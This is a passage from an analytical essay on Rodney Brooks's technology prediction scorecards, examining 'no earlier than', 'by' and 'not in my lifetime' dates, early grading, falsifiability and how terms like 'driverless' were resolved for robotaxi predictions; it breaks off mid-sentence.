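Brooks's format is closer to the fixed-probabilities version, since he names a year for a probability he considers small (NET) or large (BY). If the survey pattern holds for him, he might have seemed even more skeptical had he been given the years and asked for percentages. But the published comparison for 2023 concerns 50% dates, while a NET date concerns the early part of the curve.

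By a rough calculation, the choice of question alone would move the NET date by three years. The calculation assumes a steady yearly chance from the start of 2024, which is simpler than the curves the researchers fitted. The latest NET date with at most a 10% chance of the event happening earlier is 2026 if the 50% date is 17 years away, and 2029 if it is 34 years away.

Public forecasters also see other people's dates before they choose their own. In one experiment, researchers told software professionals how long a customer expected a task to take and instructed them to ignore that figure. The median estimate was 300 hours among those who heard 800, 60 among those who heard four, and 160 among those who heard no number. This effect is called anchoring, and Brooks might have chosen later years if he hadn't seen the company schedules he was answering. The experiment can't show that he would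 have, since he also had a reason to stay close to the claims he was disputing.

The improvement from feedback is less likely to carry over to Brooks's predictions. The software professionals got feedback after each of 40 tasks, while Brooks reviews his list once a year, and some of its dates won't arrive until the 2040s. He has far fewer chances to learn that his limits are too early or too late, and when a NET date holds, he doesn't learn how much later he could have set it.

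The easiest improvement would be for readers to name a year and ask the forecaster for a percentage. The answer may still not be useful, because a forecaster may insist, as Brooks did, that they are completely sure.

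## What can prove a date bracket wrong, and when

How soon anyone finds out that a prediction is wrong depends on its form. The examples below come from Brooks's list of 1 January 2018.

| Form | What proves it wrong | Earliest possible failure | Earliest possible success | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET 2027 | The event happens before 2027 | 1 January 2018 | 1 January 2027 | How late the event comes, and whether it comes at all |
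| BY 2018 | The event has not happened by the end of 2018 | 1 January 2019 | 1 January 2018 | How early the event comes |
| Window, NET 2022 and BY 2026 | The event happens before 2022, or has not happened by the end of 2026 | 1 January 2018 | 1 January 2022 | When in those five years the event comes |
| NIML | The event happens before 2050 | 1 January 2018 | 1 January 2050 | Whether the event ever comes |

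A NET date is proved wrong as soon as the event happens before it, but it can't be confirmed until the date arrives. A BY date is confirmed as soon as the event happens, and can be proved wrong only once the deadline has passed without it. Delay never makes a NET date wrong, and a BY date is still correct if the event happens early. For example, BY 2018 would have been just as correct if Virgin Galactic had flown its test pilots on 2 January 2018 instead of 13 December.

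Waiting for official figures can delay a verdict slightly. As Brooks pointed out in 2023, nobody knows a year's car sales until the following year. The prediction that electric cars will reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027 therefore can't be given a final grade until after New Year's Day 2027.

### What a date adds

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. He pointed out that a claim that something exists, with no limit on where or when, fails this test because nobody can search all of space and time for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example. "Driverless taxis will replace private cars" can't be refuted either, because if it hasn't happened by 2040, it could still happen later. Adding "by 2040" sets a deadline, so the prediction is proved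 wrong if it hasn't happened by then.

Similarly, a NET date makes it possible to prove a denial true. "This will never happen", like Ballmer's remark about the iPhone, can only be proved false. But if the event hasn't happened when 2027 begins, "not before 2027" is true for good. According to Popper, scientific theories can't be finally proved, because a later test could always overthrow one that has passed every test so far. Brooks's general view that new technology spreads slowly can't be finally proved either, although his individual predictions can.

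Popper also considered one claim more falsifiable than another if it rules out everything the other rules out and more. For the same event, NET 2036 is more falsifiable than NET 2030, BY 2026 is more falsifiable than BY 2030, and a window is more falsifiable than either of its limits alone. The comparison doesn't work for NET 2030 and BY 2030, which rule out different things, or for NET dates about unrelated events.

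Single probabilities do badly on Popper's test because they are hard to refute. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening before 2028. If it happens in 2027, the forecaster can reply that unlikely events sometimes happen. A longer record doesn't remove the difficulty. Almost any coin can produce any finite run of tosses, so no run strictly refutes a claim about the odds. Popper's answer was a methodological rule that researchers agree to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out.

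One early arrival therefore refutes Brooks if he meant a NET date as a hard bound, but not if he meant that an early arrival had a few percent chance. He applied the stricter reading when he marked his prediction about venture capitalists (NET 2021) as too pessimistic. On the looser reading, only a pattern of failures would count against him. If each of his 42 NET and NIML dates had an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of five or more failures would be about 1 in 700. The dates aren't independent, since one breakthrough in robotics could make several of them fail, but five failures would still be hard to explain away.

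### Whether NET predictions are unfalsifiable

NET predictions can be proved wrong until their date arrives, because the event could happen early, as it did with the venture capitalists. If the date arrives first, the forecaster is right however long the event takes.

A fairer complaint is that many "no earlier than" dates run little risk of being wrong. In a later essay, Popper argued that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who didn't know the theory would have expected something else. By this standard, a "no earlier than" date deserves credit if informed people expected the event sooner.

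Several of Brooks's dates for self-driving cars pass the test, because anyone who believed the industry in 2018 would have expected some of them to fail. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) reprinted 23 forecasts about such cars that he had collected from industry leaders in 2017. Seventeen had target dates up to 2021, and by his account none had come true.

The electric-car prediction was also risky, and the risk rose before it fell. Brooks updated his view as new sales figures came in:

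| Review | Electric share of US car sales | Brooks's view of 30%, NET 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 1.7% in 2020 | Might happen before 2027, but not by much |
| January 2023 | 6% in the third quarter of 2022 | Could happen in 2026, 2027 or 2028 |
| January 2024 | 7.2% in 2023 | Accurate or even optimistic |
| January 2025 | 8.9% in the third quarter of 2024 | Way too optimistic |
| January 2026 | 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025 | Even 10% in 2026 would take a real growth spurt |
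| July 2026 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Correct, graded early |

In January 2023 quarterly sales of electric cars were 68% higher than a year before. Brooks calculated that growth of 50% a year would bring them to 30% of the market in 2026, which would have proved him wrong. But growth slowed during 2023, and Brooks (2024) reported that manufacturers were cutting their forecasts and production. He attributed the record quarter in 2025 partly to buyers hurrying to claim a federal tax credit before it ended. People on social media had called him far too pessimistic in 2018, so this prediction contradicted what others expected and could have failed.

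### The freeway lane and the parking garage

Brooks made two other predictions about cars that were much safer than they looked. He predicted that the first public freeway lane reserved for cars driving themselves would come no earlier than 2021, and that a profitable garage where people drop off their cars at the entrance and the cars park themselves in an area without people would come no earlier than 2023. He graded each prediction correct when its date arrived.

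He had expected both to happen fairly soon. In 2018 he bet that the first such lane would be the leftmost one on Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley. A US consortium had worked on automated highways in 1997, and he thought special lanes would get self-driving cars onto freeways sooner than building a car that could go anywhere. The garage had an obvious commercial attraction because cars that park themselves can stand closer together.

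By January 2022 highway crews were rebuilding the left lanes of 101, but only as toll lanes. Brooks concluded that neither idea had failed for technical reasons, and that the promise of cars that could drive themselves anywhere had drawn everyone away from simpler approaches. He said it had been hubris to assume others would see things his way, and asked, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?"

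He deserves credit for the dates, since neither event happened before the date he gave, but less for the reasoning. In both cases he had assumed that people would be working toward the event, and as far as he could tell they weren't. A forecaster who assumed in 2018 that no one would fund a driverless lane could have given the same date for a better reason.

A third prediction, also NET 2023, concerned driverless vehicles delivering packages in a small part of a major US city. Brooks graded it correct on the same day as the garage prediction, but in this case companies had tried to do what it described. Amazon, for example, had given up its attempt, and Brooks took such failures as evidence that the problem was harder than people had thought. He gave the garage prediction the same grade even though he thought Tesla's software could probably already do the job.

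Both grades are correct, but the delivery prediction is better evidence that Brooks can judge how hard something is. To tell such cases apart, readers need to know why the forecaster chose the date and why the event didn't happen. The reason it didn't happen is often uncertain. Brooks wrote that no one "seems to be" pursuing the garage, but he didn't describe a search, and a company could have been working on such a garage without his noticing.

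A prediction can sometimes deserve credit even when nobody tries to do what it describes. Lack of interest is one of the main reasons inventions fail to spread, and the rule Brooks used to choose his dates in 2018 allowed for it. If he had given lack of interest as the reason for his prediction about the lane, the rebuilt toll lane would have supported him.

### Grading a correct date as too late

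In the same 2022 review, Brooks changed the color of his lane prediction to mark it "too optimistic". Without that change, readers would have seen a correct prediction and no sign that he had misjudged what the industry would do.

But Brooks has no fixed rule for when he gives this grade. In 2019 he spoke of using it for events that still hadn't happened "years later", but he gave it to the lane prediction after one year. In the review where he recolored that prediction, he also graded one about the first driverless taxi service correct, although he thought it would turn out to be "wildly optimistic". The taxi companies were at least still trying, which may explain the difference, but he didn't state such a rule.

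A fixed trigger is hard to add afterward because how late an event is depends on when the forecaster expected it. A three-year delay might be serious for a lane expected in 2021 but trivial for a robot as intelligent as a dog (NET 2048). The forecaster therefore has to give an expected or latest date at the start.

In a closely related prediction, Brooks said that no earlier than 2027 and by 2031, a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizable area to make room for driverless cars. In July 2026 he thought that no city, except perhaps Singapore, had considered it, and that his later date was "in grave danger". Whatever he thinks by then, the prediction will have failed if no city has done it when 2032 begins.

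A fixed trigger also matters because skeptics can more easily admit mistakes that support their general position, such as having been "too optimistic" about a technology. Brooks began 2026 by saying that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall. That may be a fair summary, and he did give up a correct grade for the lane. Still, this mistake is easier for him to admit than having been too pessimistic, and he decides when to admit it.

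### Early calls

A grade is final once no later event could change it. For a NET date, that means either that the event happened too soon or that the date has arrived. Early calls come before that point. The table lists two older ones and then the seven that Brooks made on 26 July 2026:

| Prediction | Graded | Final on | Brooks's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two customers fly around the Moon on a Falcon Heavy, NET 2020 | January 2019 | 1 January 2020 | SpaceX had changed rockets and now said 2023 |
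| Regular Hyperloop service, NIML | January 2024 | 1 January 2050 | No operating company was still working on it |
| City area without parking or human drivers, NET 2027 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Almost no city had considered it |
| Electric cars 30% of US sales, NET 2027 | July 2026 | Early 2027 | Their share was less than a third of that |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week, BY 2026 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Both companies had paused their flights |
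| Regular orbital flights for paying customers, NET 2027 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The main organizer had no flight in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 cities, NET 2028 | July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 in a year |
| Robot that physically helps the elderly with several tasks, NET 2028 | July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | No robot could reliably do even one of the tasks |
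| Robot that carries packages from the vehicle into the house, NET 2028 | July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | There had been no plausible demonstration |

Brooks graded all nine predictions before their outcomes were strictly final. His grades were therefore forecasts that eight of the predictions would hold and that one, BY 2026 for suborbital flights, would fail. In every case he was predicting that the event would not happen in the time left, which ranged from about five months to 26 years.

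The early call on the Moon flight was well supported, because SpaceX was the only company that could have proved the 2020 date wrong and it no longer planned to fly in time. The prediction also named the Falcon Heavy, so a flight on another rocket arguably wouldn't have counted. When the date arrived, Brooks didn't change his comment from the year before. This call is the only one of the nine early calls whose date has passed.

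The prediction about electric cars was almost as safe, because more than half of the sales year was over by late July. If their share had been 8.5% in the first half of 2026, it would have had to exceed 50% in the second half to reach 30% for the year, assuming similar total sales in each half. That was logically possible, but Brooks noted that manufacturers had cut production, so there probably weren't many electric cars to sell.

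The suborbital flight prediction may already have been certain to fail, depending on how many weekly flights count as a regular schedule. Fewer than 23 weeks of 2026 remained, and Virgin Galactic planned only to begin testing its new vehicles late in the year. Brooks introduced his two early verdicts on space by saying that unexpected events guaranteed his predictions were correct. That was a slip, because a few paragraphs later he conceded that he had been "too optimistic" about BY 2026. NET 2022, the other half of the window, remained correct.

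For regular orbital flights, the early call depends more on the meaning of "regular" than on anything that could happen by December. The company Axiom flew one trip with paying passengers in each year from 2022 to 2025, which some people might already call regular.

For the taxis and the two robots, Brooks had to look about 17 months ahead. He relied on the time it takes to turn a demonstration into a working service, which is a good basis for judging machines that companies must build, test and install. But his confidence about the taxis had varied. In January 2025 he wrote that services in 50 cities were not going to happen by 2028, in January 2026 he called that outcome only "unlikely", and by July he was confident enough to grade the prediction. In the meantime, Waymo had taken its cars off freeways after several safety incidents, but it was still on course for ten cities.

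### How an early call can go wrong

Brooks's electric-car prediction shows how quickly the outlook can change. Anyone who graded it in January 2023 by assuming growth of 50% a year would have marked it wrong, but two years later Brooks thought there was no way it could be wrong.

The second is his prediction about the "next big thing" in AI (NET 2023, BY 2027). In January 2022 Brooks looked for candidates and found only variations on deep learning, including the language models that were then attracting attention. He wrote that if nothing else came along, he would probably have to give himself a bad grade. Two years later he graded the prediction correct because of those same language models. A grade given in 2022 could easily have been wrong. Software can reach millions of people within weeks, so the argument from slow deployment is much weaker for AI models than for robots and taxis.

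The outlook for the suborbital prediction changed just as fast in the other direction. Late in 2025 the space company Blue Origin announced plans to expand from one launch site to three, and Brooks saw a small chance of weekly flights in 2026. At the end of January the company paused the program for two years to concentrate on landing people on the Moon. Brooks said that outside events usually delay new technology, though they sometimes speed it up. If he is right, it is safer to say early that something won't happen in time than that it will, and in all nine of his early calls he said that it wouldn't.

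Early calls still need a way to be reversed. Under one of Popper's rules, anyone who declares a scientific claim finally verified and in need of no more tests "retires from the game". An early call avoids this if it is provisional. Brooks marked the seven early calls from July 2026 with asterisks and promised to mention each prediction again when its date comes up. He didn't say what he would do if one of those calls turned out to be wrong.

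He could also have said how sure he was. If he was 97% sure of each of the seven and the risks were independent, there was about a 19% chance that at least one would have to be reversed. With 99% confidence in each, that chance falls to 7%. The asterisks don't show how likely he thought each prediction was.

The boldest early call was on Hyperloop. Brooks (2024) graded it "26 years early", when only six of the prediction's 32 years had passed. He said that no operating company was still working on the idea, but he cited only the closure of Hyperloop One, which doesn't show that no others remained. Even if he was right, someone could start again. Brooks himself expected another idea to come back. About twenty years after the 1997 consortium worked on automated highways, he predicted driverless freeway lanes, and in the 2024 review he reported that a few startups were finally looking at roads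 that communicate with cars.

Brooks had doubted that he deserved credit for the lane because nobody was building one, yet he took credit for Hyperloop when he thought everyone had stopped. One reasonable explanation is that he had expected people to try to build the lane. Brooks (2018) had argued that Hyperloop would need many inventions nobody had demonstrated, such as sealed capsules with their own life support and a way to rescue passengers stuck a hundred miles from a station. The company's closure was therefore some evidence that he had been right about Hyperloop, though it may have run out of money for other reasons, and its closure couldn't settle what engineers would build by 2050.

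## "Not in my lifetime" as a time limit

Brooks graded his Hyperloop prediction 26 years early. If he had meant "not in my lifetime" literally, the deadline would have been his death, so nobody could have said how early the grade was.

His definition avoids this by fixing the limit at the start of 2050, but "not in my lifetime" then loses its ordinary meaning. If regular Hyperloop service began in 2045, after Brooks had died, he would be wrong by his definition even though the service didn't come in his lifetime. If he lived to 100 and the service began in 2052, he would be right by his definition but wrong in the ordinary sense.

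Brooks chose the 32-year span ending in 2050 because of his age, and added that 32 is a power of two. The date doesn't estimate when anything will happen, so all six NIML events share it, however hard he thinks they are. He gave NET 2048 for a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog, and NIML for one that has any real idea of its own existence. Those dates are two years apart, but he may well expect the events to be a century apart. He also gave NIML for hour-long rocket trips between places on Earth, because he thought the world would need a major breakthrough of which nobody yet had any inkling. That reason supports "not before 2100" as well as it supports "not before 2050".

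### How the literal limit depends on age

A young person who says "not in my lifetime" rules out a much longer period than an old person does. A life table shows how much longer. It starts with 100,000 births and applies the death rate at each age to calculate how many people are still alive at each birthday. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, provide the figures for the US population. Suppose that one person turned 35 and another turned 75 on 1 January 2026, and that both said "not in my lifetime" that day:

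| | Speaker aged 35 | Speaker aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of years left | 45.6 | 12.5 |
| Year when the chance of having died reaches 10% | 2052 | 2029 |
| Year when it reaches 50% | 2074 | 2038 |
| Year when it reaches 90% | 2086 | 2047 |
| Chance of being alive on 1 January 2050 | 92% | 4% |

The calculation assumes that 2024 death rates continue. If medicine improves, both speakers' limits will move later, probably by more for the younger speaker.

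Even a listener who knows the speaker's age doesn't know the deadline, so the claim combines uncertainty about when the invention will arrive with uncertainty about when the speaker will die. Suppose both speakers think an invention has a 1% chance of arriving in any year. If they each say "not in my lifetime", the 35-year-old has about a 36% chance of being wrong and the 75-year-old about 12%, even though they agree about the technology. If they both used Brooks's limit of 2050, each would have a 21% chance of being wrong.

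If an older and a younger speaker both say "not in my lifetime", they may still disagree about the technology. For each to be 90% confident, the older speaker could put the yearly chance of its arrival as high as 0.85%, but the younger could put it no higher than about 0.23%. An early death also makes the claim more likely to come true, regardless of the speaker's skill at forecasting.

The phrase can also leave out most of what a speaker believes. In 2018, one of Brooks's readers expected to live another 30 years or a little longer, and had given up hope of meeting a self-aware android. The reader guessed that the first one would appear in 2140. "Not in my lifetime" would have summarized that view honestly, but it would have omitted that the guessed date was about ninety years after the reader's expected death.

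### Who is left to grade it

Nobody can confirm a literal "not in my lifetime" prediction until the person who made it has died, although it can be proved wrong before then. That person can no longer explain what the prediction meant, so somebody else has to decide, for example, whether a short test track with a few passengers counted as Hyperloop service. The checker also needs the date of death, which is easy to find for a famous roboticist but may be impossible to find for an anonymous commenter.

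The opposite prediction, that something will happen "in my lifetime", can be proved right at any time but can be proved wrong only when the person who made it dies. Under Brooks's 2019 scorecard, one reader said that true driverless cars would never run on open roads, while another, aged 57, expected to see them "in my lifetime". Brooks replied that they would have to see who was "righter in the long run". Waymo's taxis have arguably already proved the 57-year-old right.

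Because the time limit is a fixed year, people other than Brooks can grade his NIML predictions. They will probably have to, because Brooks expected to be "a little too exhausted" at 95 to argue about who was right, and he may not live that long. At the death rates that Arias and colleagues used, about 8% of 63-year-old men reach 95, as do about 10% of men aged 71, Brooks's age at the start of 2026. These figures are averages for American men and not a forecast about Brooks.

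### The Maes-Garreau law

Optimists also use their own lifetimes as a limit. In *Flesh and Machines*, Rodney Brooks describes a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, about colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Maes had collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the years when the predictors would turn 70. By Brooks's account, the years matched for every predictor.

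Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, turned the observation into a general law in 2007. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, he proposed that most favorable predictions about future technology give a date within the predictor's own lifetime. He named the law after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed a similar hope.

Kelly's evidence was thin. Maes hadn't kept her data, so he gathered predictions of the "singularity", the moment when AI surpasses humans and change becomes too fast to imagine. Assuming that everyone lived to 100, half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime. That is not a majority, and at 2024 death rates only about 2% of Americans live that long.

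Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested a stricter version, that people expect human-level AI right at the end of their own lives. They had 95 dated predictions and could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55. Of those 55, 12 (22%) fell within five years either side of the predictor's expected death, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the pattern didn't hold. They didn't calculate how many would fall there by chance. If the predictions were spread evenly over the 60 years around the expected death, about nine would land in that ten-year band, so 12 is not remarkable.

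They found somewhat more support for a different habit, that of putting AI 16 to 25 years away, as 34 of the 95 predictions did. One proposed explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too late for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their career. If so, these optimistic predictions are tied to the researcher's retirement, as a literal "not in my lifetime" is tied to the speaker's death.

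A later check also went against the law. If people placed AI near the end of their lives, older people would expect it much sooner than younger people, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI, which is practically zero. The check used a later version of the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the 2012 paper's finding that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions came from a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge. Neither test of the law depends on separating experts from non-experts.

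The law may still hold for the predictions Maes studied. AI Impacts suggests that wishful thinking should be stronger for technologies that might directly save the predictor's life. Copying a mind into a computer would do that if it worked, but human-level AI might not.

These tests can't show whether skeptics do the reverse and place inventions just outside their own lifetimes. Armstrong reduced every prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range. "Not in my lifetime" has no midpoint, so he couldn't have included a prediction that said only that.

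### Long-range denials that failed

Wilbur Wright made this kind of prediction and then proved it wrong himself. In a 1908 speech in Paris, excerpted in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew two years later, and Wilbur said he had avoided predictions ever since.

Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another version, in which Wilbur Wright wrote that he had expected people to fly someday, but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered his brother saying a thousand years. The first powered flight in 1903 refuted all three versions, but they set very different time limits. "Not for 50 years" would have expired in 1951. "Our lifetime" could have ended in 1912, when Wilbur died, or in 1948, when Orville did.

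The 1901 forecast came at the end of a bad season. The brothers' new glider had too little lift, and they suspected that the published figures they had used to design it were wrong. Wilbur considered the time and money they had spent and judged the experiments a failure. He took a problem that they could fix within a year or two as a sign that flight was far away.

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, made a similar mistake with better evidence. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Hut said it "may be a hundred years" or even longer before a computer beat humans at Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months of learning the game. Google's AlphaGo defeated the Go master Lee Sedol 19 years later. In a New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald, Hut then admitted that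 he had been "way off".

Hut was right about the programs of 1997. Chess computers won by searching huge numbers of moves, and Go has far too many possible positions for that. But AlphaGo combined search with what it had learned from millions of human moves and then from games against itself. A forecast for a century has to allow for methods that nobody has thought of yet, and the weakness of existing programs was little evidence of what those methods could do.

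One of Brooks's readers raised the same objection to his list. The 32 years up to 2050 are about as long as the time between the first commercial cell phones and the iPhone X, so the reader suggested that something equally dramatic could happen again. Brooks agreed that there would probably be very large changes. But he argued that phones could spread without anyone giving up what they already had, whereas driverless cars need city space that people are already using. That is a good reason to expect delays with cars, but it wouldn't have supported Hut's prediction, because a Go program doesn't need city space.

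In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to illustrate how hard it is to predict a breakthrough. They took its age as a hint that it probably wasn't "right on the cusp of being solved". On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof, which independent mathematicians verified the next day.

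Armstrong and Sotala weren't making a forecast about AI and gave no date, so nobody can say whether they were wrong. Fourteen years is a short wait for a problem that had been open for 153, but it isn't what people usually mean by "right on the cusp". Their hint does allow a rough estimate. If 2012 was a random moment in the time the problem stayed unsolved, the chance of a solution within the next 14 years was 14/167, or about 8%. Someone willing to accept a 10% risk of being wrong could reasonably have said "no earlier than 2027", and would have missed by a few weeks.

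### Long-range denials that held

These cases can't show how often long-range denials fail, because people collect the failures. Armstrong and Sotala quote an unnamed Boeing engineer who supposedly said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than a ten-seater. Even if 95% of 1,000 such predictions had held, the 50 failures would still make a long list.

Denials that proved correct are harder to find. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and their answers suggest that most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, but hardly anyone quotes them. Such answers can also be lost in a database. Armstrong and Sotala entered only the median expert's date from each collection of expert opinions they found, so dozens of cautious answers could become one prediction.

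Failed optimistic forecasts are another source. Fifteen of the AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected had already failed by 2012. In each case, anyone who had said "not by then" would have been right. The same is true of the 17 forecasts Brooks collected about self-driving cars with target dates up to 2021. But at least Brooks's sample is biased in the skeptics' favor, because he collected forecasts he expected to fail.

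A fair sample has to consist of predictions recorded before the outcomes were known, with none left out. Brooks's six "not in my lifetime" predictions qualify, but there are too few to prove much. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing, all six would hold about 74% of the time. If the chance were 20%, which is too high for anyone who claims to be sure, all six would still hold about 26% of the time.

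## How vague terms were settled when the dates arrived

A date tells readers when to check a prediction, but someone still has to decide whether the predicted event happened. Forecasters call this resolving the prediction. Brooks resolves his own predictions, and in 2018 he expected arguments about "why I was right or wrong on particular points". Several of his predictions depend on terms with no settled meaning, such as "driverless", "flying car" and "next big thing". His scorecards show how he interpreted these terms each year.

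Under a strict reading of a vague term, an event usually counts as happening later than it would under a loose one. A strict reading therefore makes a NET ("no earlier than") prediction more likely to hold and a BY prediction more likely to fail. Most of Brooks's predictions can fail only if the event comes too soon, so he usually benefits from reading the terms strictly.

### What counts as driverless

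Four of his predictions concern how far driverless taxis will spread:

- a first service in a major US city, with marked stopping points and limits on weather and hours (NET 2022)
- services in 10 major US cities (NET 2025)
- services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities (NET 2028)
- a service in one major city that takes people between any two places in its area (NET 2032)

In his 2018 tables, Brooks didn't specify whether a car counts as driverless if someone helps it from an office. In January 2019 he ruled out any human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely", as well as shuttles on fixed routes. Every service that companies had announced by then still had safety drivers on board, so he chose this meaning before he knew how any of the four predictions would turn out.

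His verdicts on actual services varied more than that early note would suggest:

| Scorecard | Taxi service | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Waymo in Chandler, Arizona | Not driverless |
| January 2023 | Cruise in San Francisco | "Truly driverless" |
| January 2024 | Cruise in San Francisco | Not driverless |
| January 2025 | Waymo in San Francisco | "Hemming and hawing" |
| July 2026 | Waymo in several cities | Counts toward the 50 cities |

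In October 2020 Waymo opened its service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to the public, with no employee in the car. News stories called it fully driverless. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, refused to count it because Waymo said the cars still had "remote overseers". He also listed nine questions for reporters to ask about any car a company calls driverless. One was whether a remote person could intervene in any way, even by setting a way point to get a stuck car moving again, so he was already concerned about remote advice as well as remote steering.

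A year later Brooks graded the prediction about the first service correct because no such service had started "in any meaningful way, even in Chandler". The word "meaningful" made the grade depend on scale, and he noted that Waymo was giving very few rides a week. This fit his 2018 explanation that his car milestones were about lasting businesses, but he had never said how many rides or cars would be enough.

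The date of this prediction also changed. Brooks still printed it as NET 2022 in January 2021, but the 2022 scorecard and all later ones have NET 2021. The change was probably a copying error, because he waited until January 2022 to grade the prediction, when a NET 2022 date falls due. It made the prediction look a year safer than it was but didn't affect the grade, since he thought no service had qualified before either date.

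### The Cruise rides

In May 2022 Brooks took three rides in one evening with Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. Brooks (2023) called the service "truly driverless". It had about 32 cars, ran from around 10:30 at night until 5 in the morning, and avoided busy streets. He thought it was decades from making a profit. His description implied that the first driverless service had arrived in 2022, the earliest year his original date allowed, though it didn't change any grade.

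In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per car and that these workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. He added that the cars resolved many of their own requests before anyone looked, and that he believed the staff figure included people who cleaned and charged the cars.

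Brooks (2024) withdrew his description, writing, "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS". He was embarrassed that the company had fooled him into thinking nobody was monitoring the cars. He could have been more suspicious, since in January 2021 he had reported that a remote employee monitored every car Cruise was testing in San Francisco, and had told reporters to ask about such monitoring.

Brooks's reversal was fair because he had learned a new fact about Cruise and applied the definition he had given in 2019. But the reversal also made him look less careful than if he had left his earlier description alone. His prediction about the first service would still have been correct if he had kept calling the rides driverless.

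### Whether remote advice is driving

Brooks (2025) acknowledged that Waymo's remote workers don't control the steering, brakes or accelerator. They give the car advice, such as telling it to go around a truck that isn't going to move. Many people wouldn't call that "operating" a car, so a Waymo taxi might be driverless on a literal reading of his 2019 definition.

Brooks makes the good point that companies wanted driverless taxis so they wouldn't have to pay drivers, and that remote staff reduce this saving. A service that needs one remote worker for every car still pays about as many people, while one that needs a worker for every hundred cars keeps nearly all the saving. His argument therefore depends on how many cars each worker oversees, and in 2021 he complained that Waymo wouldn't say whether it was more than one.

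A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave Brooks's side some evidence. According to Brooks, Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and their requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service. Waymo planned to make the cars more decisive in power cuts, so the episode shows only how much they needed people in 2025.

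In March 2025, nine months before the power cut, Brooks named the rate of human intervention as the key measure of whether self-driving taxis would succeed. A rate is easier to judge than the word "driverless", but he hasn't said how low it must be for a car to count as driverless, and the companies don't advertise their rates.

### "Hemming and hawing"

By the end of 2024 Waymo was running a service in San Francisco that, in Brooks's words, "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. His prediction was wrong by eight years if that service counted, and still open if it didn't.

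Brooks gave his "no earlier than 2032" prediction a new verdict, "hemming and hawing", and printed the date twice in the table. He uses this verdict when something he expected to take much longer seems to have happened, but the achievement isn't what companies promised. In most such cases, people think a machine is working alone when humans are helping it. He gave two reasons for not simply calling the prediction wrong. Waymo had humans in the loop, and its cars didn't pick people up and drop them off as flexibly as human drivers do.

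The objection about stopping places is stronger than it sounds, because the prediction specifies arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, and Waymo sometimes left Brooks half a block from his house in the rain. One of his 2021 questions for reporters was whether passengers could choose to stop anywhere, including three meters farther on, so he didn't invent the objection later to save the prediction. Still, he might have accepted a half-block walk as close enough if the date had been NET 2024.

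The new verdict is useful to readers because it marks the case as disputed and comes with enough information for them to grade it themselves. But Brooks created it after the Waymo service had opened, and it applies only when something seems to have arrived too early. It can therefore only improve his record, by softening failures. Brooks was open about the motive in July 2026, when he wrote, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions."

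The verdict also seems to have closed the NET 2032 prediction. In July 2026 Brooks counted nine car predictions still open, six of them dated from 2031 to 2045, and that count is right only if it leaves this one out. If Waymo got rid of its remote workers in 2028 and let passengers stop wherever they like, the event would have happened four years too soon even by Brooks's strict definition, and the prediction should be marked wrong. It isn't clear whether he would reopen it.

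### A looser definition for 50 cities

In July 2026, Brooks relaxed his 50-city prediction to allow remote help, but he still excluded services with a safety driver in a front seat. He had already judged the prediction by this looser standard in January 2025, when he wrote that even the "watered down version" wouldn't reach 50 cities in time.

Brooks may have dropped another condition without mentioning it. His 10-city prediction concerns cars that people also drive at other times, such as a private car that earns money as a taxi while its owner is at work. The 50-city prediction begins with "Such 'taxi' service as above". If that phrase includes the shared use, Waymo's fleet doesn't qualify, with or without remote workers. Brooks thought shared use was unlikely before 2050, so the strictest reading would make both predictions very safe.

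Dropping either condition works against a NET date, so Brooks was being generous to anyone who disagreed with him. But he allowed remote help only for the 50-city prediction. If he had allowed it for all four, the results might have looked like this:

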